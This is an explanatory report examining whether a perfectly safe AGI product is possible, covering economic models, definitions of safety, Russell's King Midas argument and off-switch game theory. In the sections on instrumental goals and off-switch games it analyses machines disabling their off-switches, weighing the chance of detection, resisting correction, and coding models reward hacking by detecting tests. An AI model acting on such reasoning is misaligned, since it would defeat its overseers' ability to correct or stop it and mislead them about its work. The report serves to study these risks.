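# Can a safe AGI product be built with no possibility of harm to outsiders?

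## What does the assumption of a perfectly safe AGI say, and who makes it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work at least as well as people can. The people trying to build it define it in much the same way. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* quotes the charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who describes a machine with the usual human range of cognitive abilities and possibly more.

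Some economic and philosophical arguments about AGI begin with the perfect-safety assumption. It holds that a developer could build an AGI product with no possibility of harming anyone outside the transaction, without spending extra money or time or making the product less useful. The economist Joshua Gans bases his model of AGI governance on something close to this assumption, and he calls the model's conditions idealised. Whether the assumption is plausible depends largely on how its terms are defined.

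A product is anything that one party supplies for others to use. The European Union's general law on consumer product safety, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), counts an item as a product whether or not anyone pays for it, and includes items that a firm supplies as part of a service. This broad definition suits AI, which most people rent or use for free.

External harm is harm to someone who is neither the seller nor the user. When a dealer sells a car, the dealer and the driver both gain, but a cyclist whom the driver later hits had no part in the sale. Economists call such side effects externalities, and they expect markets to produce too many of the bad ones because neither the buyer nor the seller has to pay for them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies this idea to AI, arguing that companies collect the immediate benefits of deploying a system while society bears the risk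 of misalignment, and that the market does not correct this without liability rules or some way of pricing the risk.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what the people it serves want, and misalignment is the failure to do this. Writers who use either term need to specify whose wishes count. An AGI that does what its user wants is aligned with that user, who may want something that is bad for outsiders.

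### Complete safety and free safety

The perfect-safety assumption consists of two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that the safe product cannot harm outsiders. The second is that it costs no more to make than an unsafe one, arrives no later and is just as useful.

Complete safety is easy to imagine if we accept large sacrifices for it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that safety is easy if it is the only goal, since an AGI that nobody builds harms nobody. But people would then lose everything the AGI would have done for them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a less drastic example, a model of two states racing to deploy AGI. In the model, a perfectly aligned AGI is possible, but its probability depends on how long the developer spends testing, and a state that deploys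 with no testing is almost certain to get a misaligned system. Taking the time to test can, however, lose a state the race.

Safety that is free but incomplete is more familiar from ordinary engineering. A car bonnet with a rounded edge may cost no more to press than one with a sharp edge, if the designer plans it from the start, but it will protect only some pedestrians.

### Four readings of "safe"

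A good deal of disagreement about safe AGI comes from people using the word "safe" in different senses. Four of them matter here, running roughly from the strongest to the weakest:

1. The impossibility reading: the product cannot cause external harm.
2. The threshold reading: the probability of external harm is below a stated figure.
3. The expected-effect reading: averaged over everything that might happen, with each outcome weighted by its probability, the effect on people is not negative.
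4. The acceptable-risk reading: some risk remains after all safety measures, and it is acceptable given the benefits.

The perfect-safety assumption takes "safe" to mean that harm is impossible. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for committees that draft safety standards, says the public also often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. It calls this a misunderstanding and advises committees to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", so that nobody takes the name as a guarantee.

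For the threshold reading there is a tidy formal version. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, imagine a verifier *R* that looks at a whole sequence of states of the world, *s*, and returns 1 if the sequence is in line with human interests and 0 if it is not. A system's effect on the world is then "δ-aligned" if

P[*R*(*s*) = 1] ≥ 1 − δ,

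that is, if the chance of a bad sequence is at most δ. Setting δ to zero gives the impossibility reading, near enough. (Mathematicians distinguish an event of probability zero from an impossible one, but little turns on that here.) Any positive δ gives a threshold, and the figure means little until someone says what it is counted over. Suppose it is one in a million per conversation. A service that holds a billion conversations a day could then cause nearly a thousand harms a day and still pass.

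A threshold on probability also leaves out how bad the harm is. The expected-effect reading includes severity, so it is not always the easier test to pass. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so a product with that risk might pass a threshold test but fail on its expected effect if its benefits were small. In most cases, though, the expected-effect reading is easier to satisfy, because good outcomes can offset bad ones. A fleet of driverless taxis that kills ten cyclists a year, on streets where human drivers would have killed a hundred, scores well on this reading, even though the ten may not be among the hundred who would otherwise have died.

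Regulators and standards bodies mostly work with acceptable risk. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Under the European Union regulation, a safe product presents no risk, or only the minimum risks that go with its use and count as acceptable. A product is not considered dangerous merely because a safer one is feasible. The European Commission's *Article 9* page, which reproduces part of the EU's AI Act, similarly requires that the overall residual risk of AI systems classed as high-risk, meaning the risk left after safety measures, be acceptable. These rules leave room for argument about who decides what is acceptable, since a cyclist and a driver, for example, may disagree about which risks are tolerable.

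### Gans's model

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days under a largely new board. OpenAI had begun as a non-profit with the declared aim of developing AGI for everyone's benefit, and many people saw the episode as a test of whether that kind of governance could work. In a working paper published that month by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, Gans (2023) asked whether it could have worked even if everything OpenAI believed about the world were true, and concluded that it could not. A revised version, *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, appeared in the journal *Management Science* (Gans, 2025).

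Gans assumes that the risks of AGI are real, that safe AGI products are possible, and that some socially minded funders will sacrifice some profit to pay for them. Gans's blog post for general readers, *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?*, supposes that a safe version "was possible (and could be done cheaply)". The perfect-safety assumption goes slightly further by treating safety as free. Gans's model is closer to that assumption on how complete the safety is, because its funders want to minimise the total amount of harmful, or "unrestricted", AGI in use, and a safe product adds nothing to that total. In practice, this treats harm from a safe product as either impossible or below a threshold so low that it can be left out of the calculation.

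The funders set up an organisation that sells only safe AGI and has to break even. For-profit firms can also develop AGI, at considerable cost, and are free to sell an unrestricted version. Some users want the unrestricted version and will pay more for it, while others do not care which version they get. Gans's argument depends on how much the organisation and the firms can each earn from these users.

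In an invented example with 100 users, 60 would pay 10 for either version, and the other 40 would pay 10 for the safe version and 30 for the unrestricted one. A for-profit firm with the market to itself earns the most by selling the safe version at 10 and the unrestricted version at 30, which brings in 600 + 1,200 = 1,800. Selling only the unrestricted version would bring in at most 1,200. So even a firm that doesn't care about safety has a reason to release a safe product, because doing so lets it charge the keen users more. A socially minded organisation with the market to itself and only the safe version to sell brings in 100 × 10 = 1,000.

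Now suppose the socially minded organisation gets to AGI first and would cut its price to 2 if a rival entered. The forty keen users could then buy the safe version for 8 less than it is worth to them. A rival would have to leave them at least as well off, so it could charge at most 22 for the unrestricted version and would earn 880. If AGI costs 900 to develop, the rival stays out. The organisation covers its own costs from the 1,000 it earns, and no unrestricted AGI reaches the market. Gans allows that this hopeful case can happen.

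The for-profit firm would gain 1,800 from winning the race and the socially minded organisation 1,000, so the firm has more reason to spend on winning, and the organisation's finances also hold it back. If development costs 800 instead of 900, which Gans thinks is more likely, the firm enters even if the organisation gets there first. Competition then lowers the price of the unrestricted version, and more people buy it if tastes vary more than my two groups suggest. The organisation can keep its own price high, which changes nothing, or cut it, which makes the unrestricted version even cheaper. Since the organisation can foresee this, it does best not to push hard for the lead. The for-profit firm wins either way, and the funders may at best delay that.

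Gans changed the stated reason for the failure between the two versions of the paper. In the 2023 abstract, Gans wrote that the funders' organisation cannot pre-empt for-profit firms and, once they are competing with it, has "neither the incentive nor ability" to minimise the use of unrestricted AGI. In the 2025 abstract, Gans wrote that the organisation can minimise that use, but only "at a prohibitive financial cost", and so does not pre-empt the firms. Both versions reach the same main conclusion and assume that safe products are possible. The later reason is weaker because it leaves open whether a very rich funder or a government might pay that cost. Gans had already suggested at the end of the blog post that lasting safety calls for a global, government-run effort, but did not develop the idea.

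Some real organisations resemble, or at least claim to resemble, the one in the model. Restrepo and Lehr (2025) note that leading AI firms claim a dual mandate to earn profits and improve social welfare, and that OpenAI once capped its investors' returns at a fixed multiple.

### Why grant so much?

Gans acknowledges in the post that many people deny there is any such thing as safe AGI, but sets the point aside because the aim was to build the best case for the funders and see whether they would still fail. These favourable assumptions make a negative result stronger, because if well-meaning funders fail even when safe AGI can be built, a critic cannot dismiss it by saying that the model was too pessimistic about the technology.

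Gans chose his premises to suit the question, not to state his own beliefs. In an earlier paper, *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he had argued that under a wide set of circumstances a superintelligent AGI would hold back its own most dangerous capabilities, so humans would not face the problem of controlling it. Six years later, he began from the premise that the risks are real.

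It follows that nobody should cite Gans's model as evidence that safe AGI is possible. The premise went in at the start and did no worse for being doubtful. An argument for a cheerful conclusion has no such protection. Anyone who reasons that AGI will turn out well because companies will sell safe versions of it needs those versions to exist, and if they cannot exist the argument is worth nothing. (Whether even Gans's conclusion carries over when safety is partial or costly takes some checking, since a costly safe product changes what the for-profit firm does as well.)

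Other economists do not make this assumption. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), which the NBER also circulated in the same month, treats the harmful external effects of AI as substantially uncertain and finds that regulatory approval or compulsory testing is not enough to deal with them. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), developers have to trade safety against speed.

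### The objection that nothing is safe

One response to the impossibility reading is that no technology has ever met its standard. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make this case with their verifier. They take the usual verbal accounts of the alignment problem to require δ = 0, meaning that a system that does its job as well as possible never produces a catastrophic sequence of events. They then imagine millions of robotic cars that work exactly as designed but eventually put professional drivers out of work, which leads to social unrest. The verifier returns 0 for that sequence, so the cars count as misaligned even though they didn't malfunction. Allowing a small positive δ does not help if the unrest is likely. By the same reasoning, the combustion engine is misaligned because billions of cars warm the climate, and so is cattle farming because cows give off methane. They argue that because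 this definition rules out every technology, people can't use it to identify which machines to worry about.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose to judge safety only by what they call strategic misalignment, in which a learning system changes the world in harmful ways as part of pursuing its goal. They set aside everything else, including slow knock-on effects and malicious use, as a hazard of technology in general. On this definition they can prove that systems which learn only from a fixed body of data are "safe". The proof is sound for what it covers, but this is far from the ordinary meaning of the word, and they say themselves that such a system may still cause a catastrophe once people deploy it. The distinction is useful for sorting out which learning methods need more research, but it does not help an outsider who loses a house or a life to one of the excluded hazards, which this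 report counts as external harm.

A narrower definition of harm would remove only some of the counterexamples to the zero standard. The ISO/IEC guide counts only injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment, so a driver's lost job would not qualify and the robotic-car example no longer applies. The methane and the cyclist still do, and the same guide states that all products and systems carry some residual risk. I therefore think the objection succeeds against anyone who would use the impossibility reading as a condition for selling a product. But it also counts against the perfect-safety assumption. If every product so far has failed the zero-harm test, an AGI that passed it would be the first, and it would have to pass while doing nearly all the intellectual work that people do.

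Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, goes further and rejects perfect safety even as a goal. Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, argues that the abilities that make an agent useful also make it dangerous. A robot waiter or nursing-home attendant has to cope with situations nobody foresaw, so it needs autonomy, imagination, and the ability to revise its plans and keep learning. An agent with those abilities could also deceive and disobey, and what it learns on the job could weaken the good behaviour its makers trained into it. On this view, both claims in the perfect-safety assumption are false, because safety is never complete and more of it always reduces usefulness. Minai would accept behaviour that is "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone who deals with the agent or is affected by it, which is about what we expect of well-behaved people and trained animals. This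 standard combines the threshold and acceptable-risk readings, but Minai gives no figure for "almost".

This is a position paper without an experiment or proof, and its claim that complete alignment is impossible "even in principle" is stronger than its argument supports. Being able to do harm is different from having some chance of doing it. Most people are able to push a stranger under a train, for example, but that doesn't mean there is some chance they will. The argument also depends heavily on Minai's definition of general intelligence as the ability of an autonomous agent to exploit its surroundings on its own behalf. Such an agent has its own drives, including self-preservation. An AGI, as this report uses the term, need only do the intellectual work, and part of the argument would not apply to one without drives, though it would still meet situations that its makers had not foreseen.

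## Why does Stuart Russell think a fixed objective makes a capable machine dangerous?

Minai's argument depends on machines having drives of their own, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks a machine can be dangerous without them. In his view, the danger comes from the objective that people give the machine, and it grows as the machine becomes more capable.

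### The standard model and King Midas

AI researchers have long counted a machine as intelligent if its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. A machine has no objectives to start with, so people supply one and the machine optimises it. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) calls this the standard model. A satnav that looks for the quickest route works this way, and so does a program that learns Go from a score of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Control engineers similarly minimise a cost function, and economists maximise welfare.

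In Go, the stated objective is complete because nobody cares what happens to the stones as long as the program wins. Outside the game, people care about many things at once. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) sees "very little chance" that people can state their objectives completely and correctly enough to guarantee good results when a more capable machine pursues them. He calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and whose food and family then turned to gold too. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning in 1960, shortly after seeing a draughts program learn to play far better than its creator.

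Russell gives the everyday example of a passenger who asks a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible. A car that followed this literally would drive at 180 miles per hour. If the passenger adds that it must keep to the speed limit, the car may brake and accelerate as hard as it can, swerve through traffic to stay at the limit, and push other cars aside to save a few seconds. Any injury to the people in those cars would be external harm. Each new condition removes one bad result, and after enough of them the car drives roughly as a skilled person would.

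Russell accepts that this patching can work for cars, because their effects are local and engineers can find many of the failures in simulators, or over millions of test miles with a driver ready to take over. He doubts that it would work for a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, whose actions affect the whole world. Nobody has a simulator for the whole world, and engineers may not get a second attempt if the system fails.

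### What happens to the things nobody listed

The airport story follows a general pattern that Russell (2014) describes in *Of myths and moonshine*. When a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it can change, the system will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of them.

Suppose a machine has a budget of 10 to split between two goods, *a* and *b*. The value of a split to its owner is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. But the owner included only *a* in the machine's objective, so the machine maximises √*a*.

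| Listed good *a* | Unlisted good *b* | Stated objective, √*a* | True value, √*a* + √*b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

At first the machine helps. There is plenty of *b* and little *a*, so moving a unit from *b* to *a* adds more value than it removes. At *a* = 5 the gain and the loss are equal. Beyond that point each unit moved lowers the true value, but the stated objective includes only the gain, so the machine carries on. At *a* = 8 the true value is back at its starting level of 4.24, and at *a* = 10 it is the lowest possible with the whole budget spent.

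A less capable machine that got stuck at *a* = 5 would have served its owner better, which is why Russell worries about capable machines in particular. An owner who watched only the first half of the process would have seen real improvement and no reason to stop it. If *a* is a factory's output and *b* is clean air for the neighbours, the loss of clean air is an externality, a comparison Russell has made himself.

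Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of Russell's argument. In their model, a robot changes a world with *L* features that its owner cares about, but its objective includes only *J* of them, where *J* is less than *L*. More of any feature is better, and limited resources force trade-offs. They show that if the robot settles on a final state, every unlisted feature ends at its minimum. If an unlisted feature were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on a listed feature and score higher, so it would not have stopped there.

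That alone need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. In the example above, *b* cannot fall below zero, so the true value never drops below 3.16. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and an unlisted feature must be able to fall far enough. A robot that keeps optimising will then eventually push its owner's welfare below any level you name, whichever features are listed and whichever algorithm it uses.

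Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the ranking algorithm's objective. In the paper's calculation, overall value rises, levels off and then falls quickly. It ends below its starting point whichever two the designers include.

The theorem assumes that the robot optimises its objective without limit. Real systems usually stop earlier because they run out of time, ability or permission. So the proof shows what unlimited optimisation of an incomplete objective leads to, but not how close any real machine will come to that outcome.

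### Why the off-switch may not help

Russell argues that people may not be able to switch the machine off when things go wrong, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine that has the objective of fetching coffee, and has a good enough model of its situation, can predict that it will fail if someone switches it off first. Keeping itself running then becomes a step towards fetching the coffee. Researchers call such a step an instrumental goal. Getting money and computing power are other likely instrumental goals, because both are useful for almost any purpose.

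Suppose a machine scores 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.95 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it can disable the switch without risk. A machine that maximises its expected score will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death.

The result depends on the odds of being caught, though. If tampering carries a 10% chance that people will notice and shut the machine down, the expected score from tampering is 0.90, and the machine does better to leave the switch alone. The neuroscientist Tony Zador raised a similar objection in an online exchange with Russell in 2019, pointing out that a robot that attacks people risks them fighting back. The objection is fair for weak machines but less reassuring for strong ones, since a more capable machine would be better at avoiding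 detection.

To resist being switched off, a machine must also be able to represent its own shutdown. A chess program never resists, however well it plays, because it models only the board. An AGI would know that it could be switched off. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell compares switching off a superintelligent machine to beating the Go program AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares".

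### Do language models fit the argument?

Russell first made this argument about machines that optimise a stated objective. Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, start out differently. They first learn to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it by people, so in effect they learn to imitate people. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) argued that this makes matters worse. People write in pursuit of goals, and a simple way to imitate a system that has goals is to have similar ones. Training on human text is therefore likely to produce a model that pursues human goals for itself. Wanting to get married is normal for a person, but Russell's example of a machine with a deviant goal is a chatbot that tries to persuade its user to marry it.

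The argument that a model learns goals by imitating people relies on simplicity, and other explanations fit the same behaviour. Human writing comes from millions of people who want incompatible things. A model that imitates all of them may have learned to play many characters without keeping any of their goals, and a chatbot that proposes marriage may just be continuing a love story. Russell's view would have stronger support if a model pursued the same goal across unrelated conversations, even when that interfered with the task.

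Russell also told his audience that language models do not optimise a fixed objective. This was only partly true in 2024 and is less true now. After the imitation stage, developers train their models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The score may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes a set of tests. This stage therefore follows the standard model and brings the problem of reward hacking, in which a system earns its score through a loophole.

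Suppose a developer rewards a coding model whenever its program passes the tests. This objective omits the requirement that the program actually work. The model can earn the reward by fixing the bug or by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Developers have caught coding models doing the second. This supports Russell's claim that optimisers exploit omissions, but it is much weaker evidence for catastrophe, because the developers noticed and could change the training. However, penalising the cheating they notice doesn't reduce the reward for cheating they miss.

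Another reason current models fit the Midas story badly is that they have learned much of what people leave unsaid from their training text. Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence King Midas Problem* illustrates Russell's concern with a household robot that finds no meat in the house and cooks the family cat. A good language model is unlikely to make that mistake through ignorance. The omission problem has therefore shrunk for everyday instructions, but it remains for the scores that developers use in training, because a model may know what its users want and still have learned to do something else.

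Russell had already answered the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought it impossible for a program to be clever enough to subvert human society for its goals without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell said the program might well understand them. If its objective gave those problems no weight, understanding them would not change what it did.

### Critics who see no drive for power

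Several critics think that Russell and others read human motives into machines. Zador and Yann LeCun, who was then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in a short magazine article, *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. The psychologist Steven Pinker has similarly accused people who fear AI of projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

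Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, makes a related criticism in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. In its subtitle, he calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024), which introduced an earlier version of the article, lists three fallacies that Mueller finds in predictions of disaster. One is ascribing human-like goals, desires and self-preservation to machines. The other two concern the idea of general intelligence in a machine and the power that superior calculation is supposed to bring.

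Russell's reply to LeCun and Pinker also applies to Mueller's point about self-preservation. The coffee machine disables its off switch because doing so raises its expected score, so it needs no built-in instinct to survive. The charge of anthropomorphism therefore fails against Russell's 2019 argument. It has more force against his 2024 argument, which does say that machines may acquire human goals, though he at least gives a reason: developers train the machines to imitate people. Mueller's doubt about general intelligence is a different kind of objection. If Mueller is right, nobody will build an AGI, and the assumption of perfect safety will be irrelevant.

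LeCun made a better argument in the 2019 exchange. He said that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than the objectives designers build in, and cited orangutans, which are intelligent but do not try to dominate one another. He also pointed out that the coffee machine has no further reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. Orangutans do show that intelligence can exist without a desire for power, but developers may not build machines that way. And a machine with a long or open-ended task, such as running a company, would have a reason to survive for as long as the task lasted.

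*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, a later assessment on the Alignment Forum, found the exchange confused. Its reviewer thought the two sides should have argued about how likely it is, given a machine's environment and possible objectives, that seeking power is the best strategy or that the machine learns to seek it. That seems right, because Russell's coffee example proves that the incentive can exist in a machine with a harmless-looking goal, but no one in the exchange estimated how often that incentive would determine what a real machine does.

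### Can people correct mistakes as they appear?

LeCun also thought designers would have to be remarkably stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective and no safeguards, just as car makers would be stupid to leave out the brakes. He said objectives will have unforeseen effects, so people must be able to update them, which they can do directly with machines. His example was Facebook, which had stopped ranking posts to maximise clicks several years earlier and had more recently dropped time spent in the app as a criterion.

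Russell thought the same example proved his point. Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people for hours a day, and it changed the objective only after the effects had appeared. Both men described the events accurately. Facebook's engineers could correct their mistake because the ranking algorithm could not stop them, but people outside the company had to live with the effects until the engineers did so.

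How far correction can be relied on depends on conditions that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out in an extension of their model. The owner now inspects the world at regular intervals and can rewrite the robot's objective or switch it off. If nothing else restricts the robot, the best result the owner can guarantee is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing, because it might destroy a great deal of an unlisted good for a tiny gain in a listed one. The owner can guarantee steady improvement, up to a point, if the following conditions hold:

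- the robot gives up an unlisted good only where that serves a listed one;
- the owner lists the goods that matter most at the time, and revises the list as this changes;
- the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react;
- the robot does not interfere with the owner's ability to change its objective.

In the two-good example, an owner who checks when *a* reaches 5 can stop the machine at the best possible split. If the machine takes *a* from 2 to 10 between inspections, the owner finds no *b* left. LeCun's approach is therefore sound for machines that are slow enough to watch and unable to resist. Limiting speed also makes the machine less useful, which the perfect-safety assumption does not allow. And a capable machine with a fixed objective would have a reason to gain the ability to resist, the same reason it would have to disable its off-switch.

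LeCun also suggested building a second machine whose only job is to stop the first if it misbehaves, arguing that a specialist will beat a generalist with similar computing power. Russell found the idea frightening. The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, who was trying to mediate, thought Russell was worried that the second machine would carry weapons and could also have a badly specified objective.

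Pinker has argued that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" will take care of the serious risks. Russell replied that a working safety culture consists of people pointing out possible failures and finding ways to prevent them, so having one is no reason to stop raising concerns. He added that the same advanced societies had produced Chernobyl and Fukushima.

### Which readings of "safe" are in trouble?

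Bengio suggested that the disagreement might partly be about how much safety is enough. He thought LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not, because the remaining 0.1% might include the end of humanity. If Bengio was right, LeCun and Zador were using something like the threshold reading, and Russell wanted something closer to a guarantee.

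Russell's argument is strongest against the claim that an AGI could have no possibility of harming outsiders. The maker of an AGI with a fixed objective could rule out such harm only by showing that the objective left out nothing that matters to anyone the machine might affect, and no one knows how to show that. Russell proposes dropping the fixed objective and building machines that are uncertain about what people want.

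The argument gives no probability of harm, so it cannot show that a product would fail a stated threshold. But it does make any estimate of that probability harder to trust. Engineers usually estimate a failure rate from past performance, and in the two-good example past performance is excellent until the machine becomes capable enough to go beyond *a* = 5. The argument is a bigger problem for the expected-effect reading if the main theorem's conditions hold, because a small chance of an unlimited loss can outweigh any ordinary benefit.

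The most defensible reading of "safe" is that the remaining risk is acceptable. Self-driving cars, as Russell describes them, are a case where people can find most of the objective's omissions in time and might reasonably accept the rest. Whether this could ever be true of an AGI depends on how much it can change in the world before anyone notices an omission, and on whether people can still stop it then.

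## Would a machine that is unsure what people want be harmless?

In *Human Compatible*, Russell replaces the fixed objective with three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as it can, it starts out unsure what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. Russell counts almost everything as behaviour, including choices, requests, commands, permissions and inaction.

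An assistance game is a formal version of this idea. In the simplest one, a human and a machine act in the same world and receive the same payoff, which depends on the human's preferences. The human knows those preferences and the machine doesn't. (Older papers call this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL.)

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the human's preferences as θ. At each step *t*, with the world in state *s*ₜ, the human takes an action *h*ₜ and the machine takes an action *m*ₜ. Both receive the reward *R*(*s*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *m*ₜ; θ). The machine maximises the expected total

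E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ *R*(*s*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *m*ₜ; θ)],

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The human can choose actions in the light of θ, while the machine has only the history of what has happened so far.

The machine infers what people want from what they do. Suppose a household robot gives equal odds to its owner wanting tea or coffee, and expects a tea drinker to fill the kettle 90% of the time and a coffee drinker 30% of the time. If the owner fills the kettle, the probability of tea rises to 75%. This inference is reliable only if those two percentages are about right. In Russell's example, a machine that assumed people never make mistakes would see a chess player lose through a bad move and conclude that the player wanted to lose.

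Uncertainty can help protect things that nobody listed in the objective. In the two-good example, the machine with the fixed objective √*a* spent its whole budget on *a*, for a true value of 3.16. Now suppose the machine assigns a 50% chance that *b* matters as much as *a* and a 50% chance that it doesn't matter at all. Its expected value for a split is √*a* + ½√*b*, which is highest at *a* = 8 and *b* = 2. The true value there is 4.24, much better than 3.16 but no better than where the machine started. The machine has to learn that *b* matters to reach the best split, 5 and 5, either by asking the owner or by watching what the owner does when *b* runs low.

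A machine that is unsure what people want but cannot learn more therefore still has a fixed objective. Russell likewise argues that if no further evidence about people's preferences can arrive, the machine may as well average over the possibilities and maximise the average.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, asked whether uncertainty about what people want takes away the coffee machine's reason to disable its off-switch.

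The game lasts one round. The machine is considering an action worth *U* to the human, who knows *U*. The machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human (for instance by disabling the switch). It can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the machine off. Or it can switch itself off. Being off is worth 0.

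| Machine's move | Payoff if the human would switch it off | Payoff if the human would let it act |
|---|---|---|
| Announce and wait | 0 | *U* |
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(*U*) be the probability that the human lets an action worth *U* go ahead. The machine's incentive to defer, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better of the other two moves:

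Δ = E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max{E[*U*], 0}.

Theorem 1 covers a rational human, who lets the action go ahead exactly when *U* is not negative. Then Δ is never below zero, so the machine loses nothing on average by waiting. If the machine also assigns some probability to *U* being positive and some to *U* being negative, Δ is above zero and waiting is the single best move.

The proof rests on what a rational human does to the possible outcomes. The human replaces every negative *U* with 0 and leaves every positive *U* alone. A machine that acts at once has to take the negative values as well, and a machine that switches itself off gives up the positive ones. Working this through gives

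Δ = min{E[*U* | *U* > 0] · P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · P(*U* < 0)}.

The first term is what the machine would give up by switching itself off, the second is the loss it would risk by acting at once, and neither can be negative.

The machine gains by waiting for the human's decision because that decision depends on *U*. A lightning strike could also switch the machine off, but the machine would gain nothing by exposing itself to one, because whether lightning strikes doesn't depend on whether the plan is good.

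### A worked example

Suppose a machine is considering an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If the machine waits, a perfectly rational human would allow the action if it was good and stop it if it was bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The machine's incentive to defer is the difference, 6.

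People make mistakes, so now let the human err at a rate *e*, both by stopping good actions and by allowing bad ones. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.2 × *e* × 30 = 8 − 14*e*.

This is more than 2 only while *e* is below 3/7, or about 43%.

| Human's error rate | Value of waiting | What the machine does | How often the harmful action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Waits | 0% |
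| 0.2 | 5.2 | Waits | 4% |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | Waits | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1 | Acts at once | 20% |

At an error rate of 0.2, the machine defers to the human, as Russell would wish, and is right to, because waiting has a much higher expected value than acting. But the harmful action still goes ahead 4% of the time. The theorem is about expected value, which can be high even when some outcomes are very bad. As the human becomes less reliable, harm rises slowly until the machine stops asking, and then more than doubles, as the last row shows.

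Even the 0% in the first row does not rule out harm to outsiders. *U* is the action's value to the person playing the game, so an action that injures a neighbour counts as harmful only if the player minds.

### People who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew that the rational human was a strong assumption. They point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the toddler a big red off-switch. To study such cases they model a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake, and a machine whose belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to defer becomes

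Δ = σ² · E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| · P(*C*).

Here π′ is how quickly the human's approval rises as the action gets better, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The machine will defer if it is very unsure and the human's decisions track *U* closely, but not if it is confident and the human is erratic.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, thought that bell curves and this pattern of error were often unnatural assumptions. They worked out the machine's best move for any belief and any pattern of mistakes by treating an unreliable human as a rational one who sometimes wants the exact opposite. Their analysis lets the human's error rate differ between good and bad actions, which matters for safety. If the human in the worked example never stops a good action but absent-mindedly approves 90% of bad ones, waiting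 is worth 8 − 5.4 = 2.6, so the machine still defers. The harmful action then goes ahead 18% of the time, compared with 20% if the machine never asked. A machine that always asks permission can therefore still do a lot of harm if its owner approves requests out of habit.

### What asking costs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a machine is most useful when its uncertainty about what people want matches the evidence it has. Extra uncertainty strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it worse at choosing what to propose. This loss is larger when the machine has more actions to choose from, as an AGI would. The result also counts against the idea, part of the perfect-safety assumption, that safety doesn't make a product less useful.

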